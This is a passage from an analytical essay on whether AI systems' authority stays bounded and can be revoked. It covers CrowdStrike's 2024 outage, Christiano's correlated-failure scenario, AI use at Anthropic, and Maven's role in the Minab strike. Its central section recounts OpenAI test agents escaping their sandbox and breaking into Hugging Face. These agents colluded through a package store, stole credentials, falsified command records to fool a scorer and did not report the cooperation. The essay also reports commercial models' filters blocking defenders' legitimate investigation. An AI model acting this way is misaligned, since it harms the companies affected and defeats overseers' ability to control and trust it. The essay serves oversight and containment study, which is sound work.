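The second condition, a common cause, matters even more than the number of organisations. Suppose that each of the 300 organisations has one agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something destructive in any given week. If the agents fail independently, the chance of at least one failure that week is

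1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%,

while the chance that all 300 fail together is 10⁻⁹⁰⁰, which is as good as impossible. Somebody would probably see a first failure within a month or two and could warn everyone else. Now suppose instead that one cause triggers all 300. On average, nothing happens in 999 weeks out of 1,000, and in the remaining week every agent fails. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, 0.3 a week, but in the second case there is no small failure to learn from.

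Copies of a model would probably fall in between. They share the same weights, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all. But they work from different instructions and data, and Malik and colleagues point out that a language-model agent may act differently even when given identical inputs. So a trigger that works on one copy might fail on many others.

### The CrowdStrike update

An accident on 19 July 2024 shows how far a single supplier can reach. The security company CrowdStrike makes software that runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. That day it sent customers a small file of new detection rules. The rules referred to a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one.

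CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Many machines crashed again on each restart before they could receive a corrected file, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days.

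Each customer had given CrowdStrike deep access to its own machines for a sensible reason. CrowdStrike's control plane combined these grants into authority over 8.5 million machines, which no customer had given it. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of the software, but their settings didn't apply to this type of file. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and gives customers more control over when they arrive.

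All four conditions held here without any AI. The customers ran the same software, a single file triggered the fault, the software had enough access to crash Windows, and a response in 78 minutes was too slow. CrowdStrike's authority was already comparable in reach and spread to what an AI holds fairly late in a takeover scenario. But crashing a machine is much easier than controlling it. The crashed machines were no use to anyone, and CrowdStrike's staff stayed in charge of the control plane throughout. The accident is good evidence that limited grants of authority can add up to serious damage, but weak evidence that they can add up to a seizure of control.

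It was also very easy to notice. A hostile AI that wanted to keep its access would avoid crashing anything, and might have far longer than 78 minutes. But it would have to do something more complicated than crash a computer, and do it on many different networks without making a mistake that exposed it.

### Christiano's correlated failure

In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how automated systems might fail together without a shared control plane. In training, developers select systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well because doing so gains it influence. Some influence-seeking systems might therefore pass every test. While people can still correct failures, such a system does best by continuing to behave well.

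As society comes to depend on automation, companies and governments fix the failures they see, which may remove the clumsy systems and leave the careful ones. Eventually people couldn't recover if many automated systems failed together. Christiano argues that this changes the systems' incentives, because they may gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from cooperating with existing institutions.

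The trigger could be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems behave badly in response, which makes the shock worse. That puts other systems in situations unlike those they were trained for, and more of them fail. People panic and make mistakes too. Like the agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the systems don't need to communicate, since each can respond to the same events.

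Christiano's account depends less on all the agents using the same model, but it makes a stronger assumption, that training often produces systems that seek influence and hide it. Someone who rejects that assumption can still accept a milder version, in which ordinary systems with no hidden aims all fail under conditions that nobody tested. These failures could cause enormous damage, but no AI would be trying to keep control afterwards.

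### Tenants, suppliers and isolated networks

A sceptic can reply that the calculation shouldn't add together the fleets of 300 organisations, because a separate agent administers each one. Each organisation has its own tenant, and a role in one tenant gives no permissions in another. An agent that misbehaves at a bank in Leeds can't use its permissions to administer laptops at a hospital in Ohio.

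This reply works well for agents that each organisation builds for itself, but less well for agents it gets from a supplier. Datadog Security Labs explains that one blueprint can produce agents in many tenants and holds the credential they all use to sign in. Whoever controls the blueprint can therefore act as all its agents, with whatever permissions each customer has granted. Compass Security confirmed that inheritable permissions also work across tenants. The supplier has a control plane much like CrowdStrike's, although the permissions behind it may be much weaker. An AI would have to obtain the blueprint's credential, which ordinary permission to work in one customer's tenant doesn't provide.

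The sceptic can also point out that organisations buy from different suppliers. If the 10,000 organisations divided their business equally among four unrelated models, a fault in one model would expose about 75 fleets instead of 300. The protection is smaller if several suppliers build on the same model. Different models could also share weaknesses if their developers used similar data and training methods. And in Christiano's scenario, a war or a cyberattack could disturb all four models at once.

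Finally, many factories, power stations and water works keep their control systems on separate networks, some with no connection to the internet, so a local administrator's rights on office laptops don't extend to a turbine. If only a tenth of the 75 exposed organisations connect their office and industrial systems closely enough for an agent to cross between them, seven or eight are left. Both this figure and the original 300 are hypothetical, but they show how quickly a few ordinary precautions can reduce the total.

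Isolating the networks that run industrial equipment does more to stop an attacker from controlling the equipment than from disrupting the work that depends on it. In July 2024, Delta's aircraft could still fly, but the airline had trouble locating its crews because its crew-tracking software had fallen behind. An AI that disabled the office computers of a few hundred well-chosen companies could stop a lot of physical work without touching any industrial equipment. To run that equipment for its own purposes, it would still have to get onto the isolated networks or persuade the people who work there to help.

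## Do the limits hold, and can authority be withdrawn?

Microsoft's decisions about what to allow or block assume that agents stay within their permissions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing went far beyond theirs and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The case is unusually well documented because both companies published accounts and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' reasoning.

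### What the agents were allowed to do

The agents were taking a routine test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, and an internal research model that was trained to be highly persistent and did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most the models could do.

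Each agent worked in its own isolated container, with tools for writing and running code. It had no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact the other agents, but it could install software packages from an internal store that many agents shared. On paper, its authority was limited to changing things inside its container and fetching packages from the store, and it ended with the test.

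Many of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other. Each agent had instructions to use only one particular weakness. Agents that couldn't do so began looking for ways to cheat.

### What they reached

Agents got out to the public internet through the package store on 8 July, and also used it to leave messages for one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most seem to have hoped to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

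Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained full control of at least one of the servers running those programs and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

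Part of that authority was in place before the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies one shared system account that had administrator rights over several internal clusters because of a set-up error. The agents got control of that account, which let them administer the clusters.

Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, agents became administrators of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

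| Measure | What OpenAI gave each agent | What agents reached between them |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One container and a shared package store | Parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's production systems, plus a few outside accounts |
| Depth | Change, inside the container | Administer, on some clusters |
| Duration | One test run | About two and a half days inside Hugging Face, and longer, with interruptions, at OpenAI |
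| Revocability | High | Lower, since both companies had to rebuild machines |
| Power over oversight | None | Some |
| Spread | One sector | One sector |

The entry for power over oversight rests on two pieces of evidence. The first is the credentials for the monitoring tool, although OpenAI doesn't report that agents used them to switch anything off. The second is a set of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those Wijk and colleagues had, in which an agent had falsified the record of a command. All of these were small, obvious experiments meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI was referring only to training runs, which Wijk and colleagues didn't examine.

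This is close in depth to what Agent-4 has at OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. But OpenBrain gave Agent-4 its security role, whereas OpenAI's agents took nearly everything in the right-hand column. They also did much less with it than Agent-4 does. They were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI reports no attempt to copy the models' weights to other computers or to prevent a shutdown.

### Who noticed

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. They span about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the company's summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents spent only the last two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, after getting out of OpenAI's test environment and looking for a way in.

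Hugging Face was the first to realize that it was under attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort real warnings from everyday noise. Several other tools had also produced warnings, but nobody connected them during the attack. The attack was busiest on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

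OpenAI had earlier warnings and responded to them less strongly. On 27 June a security tool flagged odd traffic, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the package store as a message board. The people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had made themselves its administrators. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced it with a rebuilt version. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight on 8 July.

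OpenAI then noticed nothing for eleven days. On 17 July, after reading about the break-in, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. The alert that led to a full investigation came on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own systems. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its clean-up, and the companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

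Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI about the unauthorised cooperation, and none did.

### How the access ended, and what survived intact

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. It closed the routes they had come in by, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read support that date. The attack was already fading by then. The number of actions fell by about half on 12 July, and a large share of the agents, including all of the main coordinators that the team identified, stopped running around the start of that day. The team could not find out why. The defenders may therefore have had some luck, and it is unclear how fast they could have removed the agents if the attack had still been at full strength.

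At OpenAI, responders began stopping the test runs on the afternoon of 19 July. Over the following hours they shut down six programs that agents had set up, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July the company had shut down the workloads using that family of models and locked away the weights. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

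The agents changed little. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and its published software was clean. The only customer content agents opened was five datasets that appeared related to the test. Agents edited a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never became part of a product. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

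Security controls helped limit the damage. Dubach counts 84 occasions on which Hugging Face's systems refused an agent access to stored credentials or keys. But agents did get permission to write to some of the company's code, which seems to have been safe mainly because damaging it wouldn't have helped them pass. At least one agent decided against deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks", though it kept using its stolen access. A different system with the same access, or a person directing one, could have caused far more harm.

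### When does a permission limit a system?

A permission limits a system only if the system cannot extend its own access, or could but doesn't. The description "bounded" is much more reliable in the first case, because the limit holds whatever the system tries to do. In the second case, the limit depends on the system's behavior, which may change with the next model or when the system is given an impossible task.

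The number of agents matters as well. Suppose that one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out during a test. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

A limit that stops 999 agents out of 1,000 is not much use if the last one can share what it finds with the others. These numbers are invented, but agents did share what they found. When one came across working credentials for Hugging Face, it posted them for the rest to use.

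Software that enforces permissions can also enforce them incorrectly. Silverfort found a flaw in Microsoft's Agent ID Administrator role that let someone assigned to manage agents take over other applications' accounts as well. Until Microsoft patched the flaw in April 2026, the role's description understated what its holder could do.

Simulated attacks give some idea of what models can get past. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts build practice networks with a chain of weaknesses. A model is given initial access to the network and tries to work along the chain without human help. AISI found that models' hacking abilities advanced rapidly up to February 2026, then jumped again with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

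These simulated networks are easier targets than a well-defended company because they have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The lack of defenders probably matters most for whether authority can be withdrawn. In July, defenders eventually removed the agents from both companies' systems, but the simulations have nobody to do this. Success on such a network is evidence that a model can expand the limited access it was given, but not that it could keep control once somebody noticed.

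Other tests use real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this newer OpenAI model solved 39% of the hard challenges in one such test, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category. Some limits therefore still hold, but they may not hold against a successor released months later.

Those results concern what models can do when a tester asks them to attack, but evidence suggests that models may also exceed their authority unasked. In September, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

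OpenAI replied that the July agents were running without the protections its customers get. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models were less likely to attack outside systems, in some experiments by a factor of more than 100. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. This is a fair point, and Dubach is right that one unusual test can't show how often agents will do such things. But the outside team had no mandate to check OpenAI's safeguards, and even a hundredfold reduction could leave many attacks, since the July tests alone launched tens of thousands of agents and customers run far more.

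### From expiry to the power switch

Revocation can mean anything from letting a password lapse to switching off a building. In rough order of severity, the steps are:

1. Let the credential expire. Nobody has to notice anything or make a decision, which makes this the most dependable step against a system that can't renew its own access. On 9 July, though, agents obtained access tokens that were valid for a year.
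2. Cancel the credential and remove the role. This blocks new requests, though some access can linger for hours, as local administrator rights do in Microsoft Entra.
3. Delete whatever accounts and keys the system has made for itself. Somebody has to find them all first.
4. Stop the program. This ends what the agent is doing but leaves behind what it has done. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model came across material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to become administrators again.
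5. Cut the network connection. OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing traffic from the research environment, including traffic from work that had nothing to do with the incident.
6. Rebuild the machines from clean copies, in case something is still hidden on them.
7. Withdraw the model everywhere, by stopping every copy and locking away the weights.
8. Cut the power.

The later steps rely less on software that an intruder may have altered. An agent with administrator rights can restore a deleted account, but it can't run on a computer without power. The later steps also stop more legitimate work, so people put them off. Even the last step, cutting the power, affects only machines that somebody can identify and reach, which is why it fails in the scaled-LLM scenario.

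OpenAI was able to get as far as the seventh step because it controlled all the computers running the models. The agents had broken into other people's systems, but they were operating them remotely, so once OpenAI stopped the models, nothing was left to send instructions. If the agents had copied their weights to those systems, steps 4 and 7 would each have needed the cooperation of every company or government that held a copy.

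### How much can an agent do before someone removes it?

The speed of revocation matters because agents work quickly. A simple formula gives the scale of the problem:

actions before removal = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to revoke)

The July figures closely match it. The recovered actions span 107.8 hours, and 17,600 ÷ 107.8 is about 163 actions an hour. The daily totals that noze lists add up to 17,613, which is consistent with the rounded figure. The pace was very uneven. The agents averaged 47 actions an hour on 10 July, while they were mostly exploring, and 320 on 11 July, once they had found a way in.

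At OpenAI, detection took longest, but the delay after detection may have done more harm. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. At the earlier average rate, the agents could have taken about 900 actions in those five and a half hours. During that time they made some of their deepest inroads into OpenAI's systems: they read the 956 secrets, took full control of a server and created a new administrator account.

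OpenAI has since set itself tighter limits. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds worrying behaviour. If the people on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. If pausing takes another half hour, the whole response takes 1.5 hours, which is enough time for about 245 actions at the average rate or 480 at the peak. In July, a response that fast would probably have stopped the agents before they became administrators at Hugging Face, which took them most of a day. OpenAI also says that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement with hindsight, after its own monitoring had failed.

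The formula counts actions, not harm. Fortune (2026) notes that most of the 17,600 actions failed. But a single action can cause serious harm, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. Authority cannot realistically be revoked fast enough to stop an action like that, so the only protection is to require approval beforehand.

It also assumes that people have to revoke access only once. The clean-up of 5 July was fairly thorough, and it gave OpenAI about two days. At Hugging Face, the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. If an agent can get back in, people have to revoke its access again each time, and the total time depends on how many rounds it takes to remove the agent for good.

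### When switching off costs too much

The time to decide depends less on technology than the other two delays in the formula do. It should have been short in July, because the main model was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used, and no customer would have noticed its absence. Even so, staff let the run continue in June, and the tests resumed in July one day after the clean-up.

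The decision is much harder if an organisation depends on the system. Suppose a company suspects that an agent running its network is hostile. Let C be the cost of switching it off, H the harm it will do if it is hostile and stays on, and p the probability that the suspicion is correct. Switching it off is worthwhile if

p × H > C, or in other words p > C ÷ H.

If the harm would be £50 million and the company can go back to manual control for £1 million, it should do so once it thinks the harm is 2% likely. If it has let its engineers go and an outage would cost £20 million, it should wait until it thinks the harm is 40% likely. The second company therefore needs much stronger evidence to act on the same threat. If gathering that evidence requires another day, an agent working at the July rate will take about 3,900 more actions.

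Authority can be formally revocable but very hard to revoke in practice. An administrator can still shut the system off, but each year the company has more to lose by doing so. In *AI 2027*, humans could probably still "pull the plug" in December 2027, but they don't, mostly because they fear falling behind China. A hospital or a power company could get into a similar position without any rival if its staff forgot how to work without the system.

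Companies can keep C low. They can keep enough trained staff to run the essential parts of the service by hand, and have them rehearse doing so. They can make partial revocation possible, so that an agent under suspicion loses its power to make changes but continues to monitor and advise. Zhao and colleagues recommend this kind of demotion for online services. Companies can also keep a second system from another supplier in reserve. These measures cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, and a company that adopts AI to save on staff will be tempted to cut them.

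Defenders can come to depend on AI too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to run an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. Wijk and colleagues had so many transcripts to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. If the only system fast enough to investigate a model is another copy of it, withdrawing the model also removes the means of finding out what it did.

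### Emergencies that no single company can end

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) considers what should happen when a problem has grown beyond the company where it began. It follows an emergency from detection through escalation to containment, and urges governments and developers to decide in advance what counts as a warning sign, who has to be told and who may order a shutdown. The July incident was a small test of escalation, and the result was poor. By 13 July Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were, and OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done. The two companies took a week to connect the attack to OpenAI's agents, and they did it partly by accident. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had the same difficulty on a larger scale.

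Some of the remedy is simple and doesn't depend on any advance in the science of AI safety. Dubach suggests that whoever runs a risky test should have a tested way to contact any outside organisation it might affect, and should stop the run as soon as it crosses a boundary, even if continuing would be scientifically interesting. OpenAI is building tools to halt every test of a given type at once, and deciding in advance who has the right to pause work or isolate a system. These measures shorten the time it takes to decide what to do.

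If an AI had spread to computers around the world, the remaining options would be drastic. Vermeer considers three in another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). Governments could set off nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics over a wide area. They could try to shut down the internet. They could also release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power.

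None of these options is attractive. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres would also damage the power grid, and it might miss machines that are shielded or far away. The internet has no central switch, and shutting it down would cut off the people trying to coordinate a response. A program designed to spread across the world's computers and fight another AI could itself get out of control. In the formula for switching off, C has become so large that a government would have to be nearly certain of a catastrophe before it acted, and that certainty might come too late.

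What OpenAI did in July, when it lost some research time, is very different from what a government could do about an AI with copies in many countries. The difference depends mostly on who holds the weights. As long as a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can end all of the model's authority, granted or taken, within days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer doesn't have that power, and each organisation that has given a copy something to do must withdraw that copy's authority separately.

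## Where does AI already hold authority closest to the scenarios?

AI companies are the obvious place to look for authority like Agent-4's in *AI 2027*. A company can withdraw its own model faster than anyone else can, but it may also let that model work closer to the weights, training systems and monitors than any customer could. Armed forces matter because in several scenarios AI helps choose targets. Automated cyber defence gets less attention in the scenarios, although its software already acts on whole fleets of computers without prior approval.

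### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures. In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, the company said that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story from the same month, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, and worked with people on more than 90% of the research. Anthropic says that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured.

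According to the same story, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out, which took more than a billion decisions that month. Software must have made nearly all of them, because the job would require more than 17,000 full-time staff if a person took ten seconds over each. The agents therefore have operational authority, and it is formal because Anthropic chose a set-up in which no human decides on most of their actions.

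The screening blocked about one action in 47,000:

10⁹ ÷ 47,000 ≈ 21,000 a month, or nearly 700 a day.

Some of the blocked actions were probably harmless. The figure also can't show how many dangerous actions got through. If all 21,000 were dangerous and the screen catches 99% of dangerous actions, it missed about 215. If it catches half, it missed another 21,000. Anthropic could estimate the share it catches by planting dangerous actions and counting how many the screen stops.

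### What shares of code leave out

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. That figure measures whether a person had to be involved, while Anthropic's 90% measures who wrote the code. An engineer who tells a model what to build and corrects it twice would add to both. The Decoder reports that human developers review Google's AI-written code (*Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*), so even the other 12% of changes at DeepMind may have needed someone's approval.

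Neither company's percentage shows who controls the important systems, and neither does the telecoms industry's automation rate. The companies' percentages don't show whether an agent can start or alter a training run, copy the model's weights, or edit the tools that monitor it.

A large share does affect effective authority, though. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In its filing, Anthropic put daily code contributions per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If engineers spent no more time on review than they did in 2024, code that once got an hour of attention would now get

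60 minutes ÷ 45 = 80 seconds.

The real fall must be smaller, since engineers now spend more of their day directing and reviewing. AI can do some of the checking, but then it holds part of the authority to approve. A person has the same formal authority whether they click "approve" after 80 seconds or after reading for an hour.

### What Anthropic's risk report discloses

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, deals with access more directly, covering the security of model weights, the sandboxes that confine agents, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block actions. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through the eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's report. Four of them involve a model leaving backdoors in code for a later model to use, poisoning its successor's training data, copying itself out of the company, and keeping an unauthorised copy running inside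 the company. These are fairly close to the *AI 2027* story, in which Agent-4 shapes its own successor.

Anthropic also disclosed gaps in its safeguards, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unrestricted and unmonitored. Monitoring of past activity still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters, according to a blog post on the report's security content (ai.rud.is, 2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending this monitoring to most internal use of Anthropic's frontier agents. The company is also building controls to prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Such accidents can give an agent authority that nobody decided to grant, and that authority wouldn't show up in official policy or in the share of code written by AI.

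Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company did so because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, while maintaining that its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Those arguments include the claim that Anthropic would catch a model attempting something serious. thezvi doubts this because Anthropic didn't notice its models hacking real websites during tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. That seems a strong objection, since reading old transcripts can reveal what an agent did but doesn't limit the agent's authority while the agent is using it.

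Outsiders can check the arguments better than the permissions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic understandably wanted to avoid helping its competitors, but the redactions mean readers have to take more on trust.

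Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. METR's headline estimate is a doubled pace, but the figure could range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

### Models that never leave the company

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Apollo warns that such systems may have weaker safeguards than public ones and wider permissions to use company resources, modify code and run commands. Other AI systems may also use them, so that one model assigns work to another without a person reading the exchange.

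Apollo expected companies to use their best models internally for long periods, perhaps without ever releasing them. Anthropic's Model 2 is now an example. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Model 2 is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and thezvi adds that Anthropic intends it for internal use only. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Independent researchers can't buy access to Model 2 to test it, so they know less about it than about released models, even though it may be doing some of the most sensitive work.

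Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes a danger that requires a system to be doing AI research, be highly capable, and covertly pursue goals of its own, which it could then pass on to its successors. Apollo's earlier paper describes how a system might reach that point by gradually establishing persistence across the company's infrastructure, altering training pipelines and making hidden copies. Companies' AI systems already meet the first condition and increasingly meet the second. Whether any meet the third is much less certain, but a system that covertly pursues its own goals is by definition trying to hide this, so a developer could deploy one without knowing.

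Most of Apollo's remedies would have companies decide who may use an internal model, and for what, before anyone starts using it. Apollo wants companies to test for scheming before internal use, set tiers of access, and create a technical team to oversee deployment and a separate board to make decisions.

Companies want AI to do much more of this research. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted in 2025 that an automated researcher was a few years away. Apollo also cites Anthropic leaders, who have discussed automating the whole research process. Like the forecasts for a superhuman researcher, these goals are about what AI will be able to do, not how much authority it will hold.

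OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its security, but no public evidence suggests that Anthropic has done the same with Claude. Even if Claude can't edit logs, it may already have some indirect influence over oversight, because it helps develop safety methods, some of which may one day constrain its successors. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the part used for research carried out by AI.

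### Maven and the Minab school

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence records, suggests targets and helps military staff plan strikes. US forces used it in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams worked in parallel, each could have spent about 29 minutes on a target, but the number of teams isn't public. Planners also prepare many targets before a war starts, so the pace alone doesn't prove that people approved strikes without checking them.

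On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, Iran. Erfan (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime.

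The cause of the strike is still disputed. President Trump blamed Iran. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline overstates their account, because the Pentagon has published no findings and the officials name AI as only one of several causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

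The review could settle much of this. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, members of Congress demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By late November the Pentagon still hadn't released them.

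Formal authority over the Minab strike most likely stayed with people, since no public account describes Maven launching a weapon by itself. David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose Claude reportedly ran inside Maven at the time, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such cases. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. Neither man took part in the strike, so their statements are weak evidence about Minab in particular.

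It is harder to tell who held effective authority. Suppose Maven recommended the school because an old record listed the site as military, and an officer checked the recommendation against the same record. The officer would have approved it honestly, but the check would have added almost nothing. An independent check would have required a recent image or someone who knew what the building was. Judging how much authority people really had would require the Pentagon to publish how many of Maven's recommendations they rejected, how long they spent on each and what other evidence they used.

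*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* proposes a more practical approach. A defence agency tests a model on tasks similar to the agency's real ones and collects the wrong answers. For each wrong answer, the agency identifies which tools and permissions would turn the mistake into harm, then restricts them while leaving the model able to do the job correctly. If a model labelled a school as a barracks, for example, the agency might require a recent image before the model could pass any site to strike planners. The restriction would work whether the error came from bad data or bad intentions, but this approach would only cover errors that appear in testing.

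### Rules on human judgement

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. Senior officials must review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive those reviews if there is an urgent military need. Some systems that defend bases or ships under human supervision are exempt from the reviews.

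Some weapons have held operational authority for decades. A Patriot air-defence battery can fire at incoming missiles automatically while its crew watches. In 2003, Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The crews could overrule the system, but they had very little time to do so and little reason to think it was wrong.

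Maven is less directly involved in firing than a Patriot. It recommends targets and isn't itself a weapon, so the directive fits it awkwardly. An army could follow the rules for every missile it fires and still rely too heavily on the software that recommended the targets.

Nuclear weapons have stricter rules. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month Congress adopted a policy statement that AI shouldn't compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on their use. None of these commitments is a treaty with inspections, and a later government could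 reverse them.

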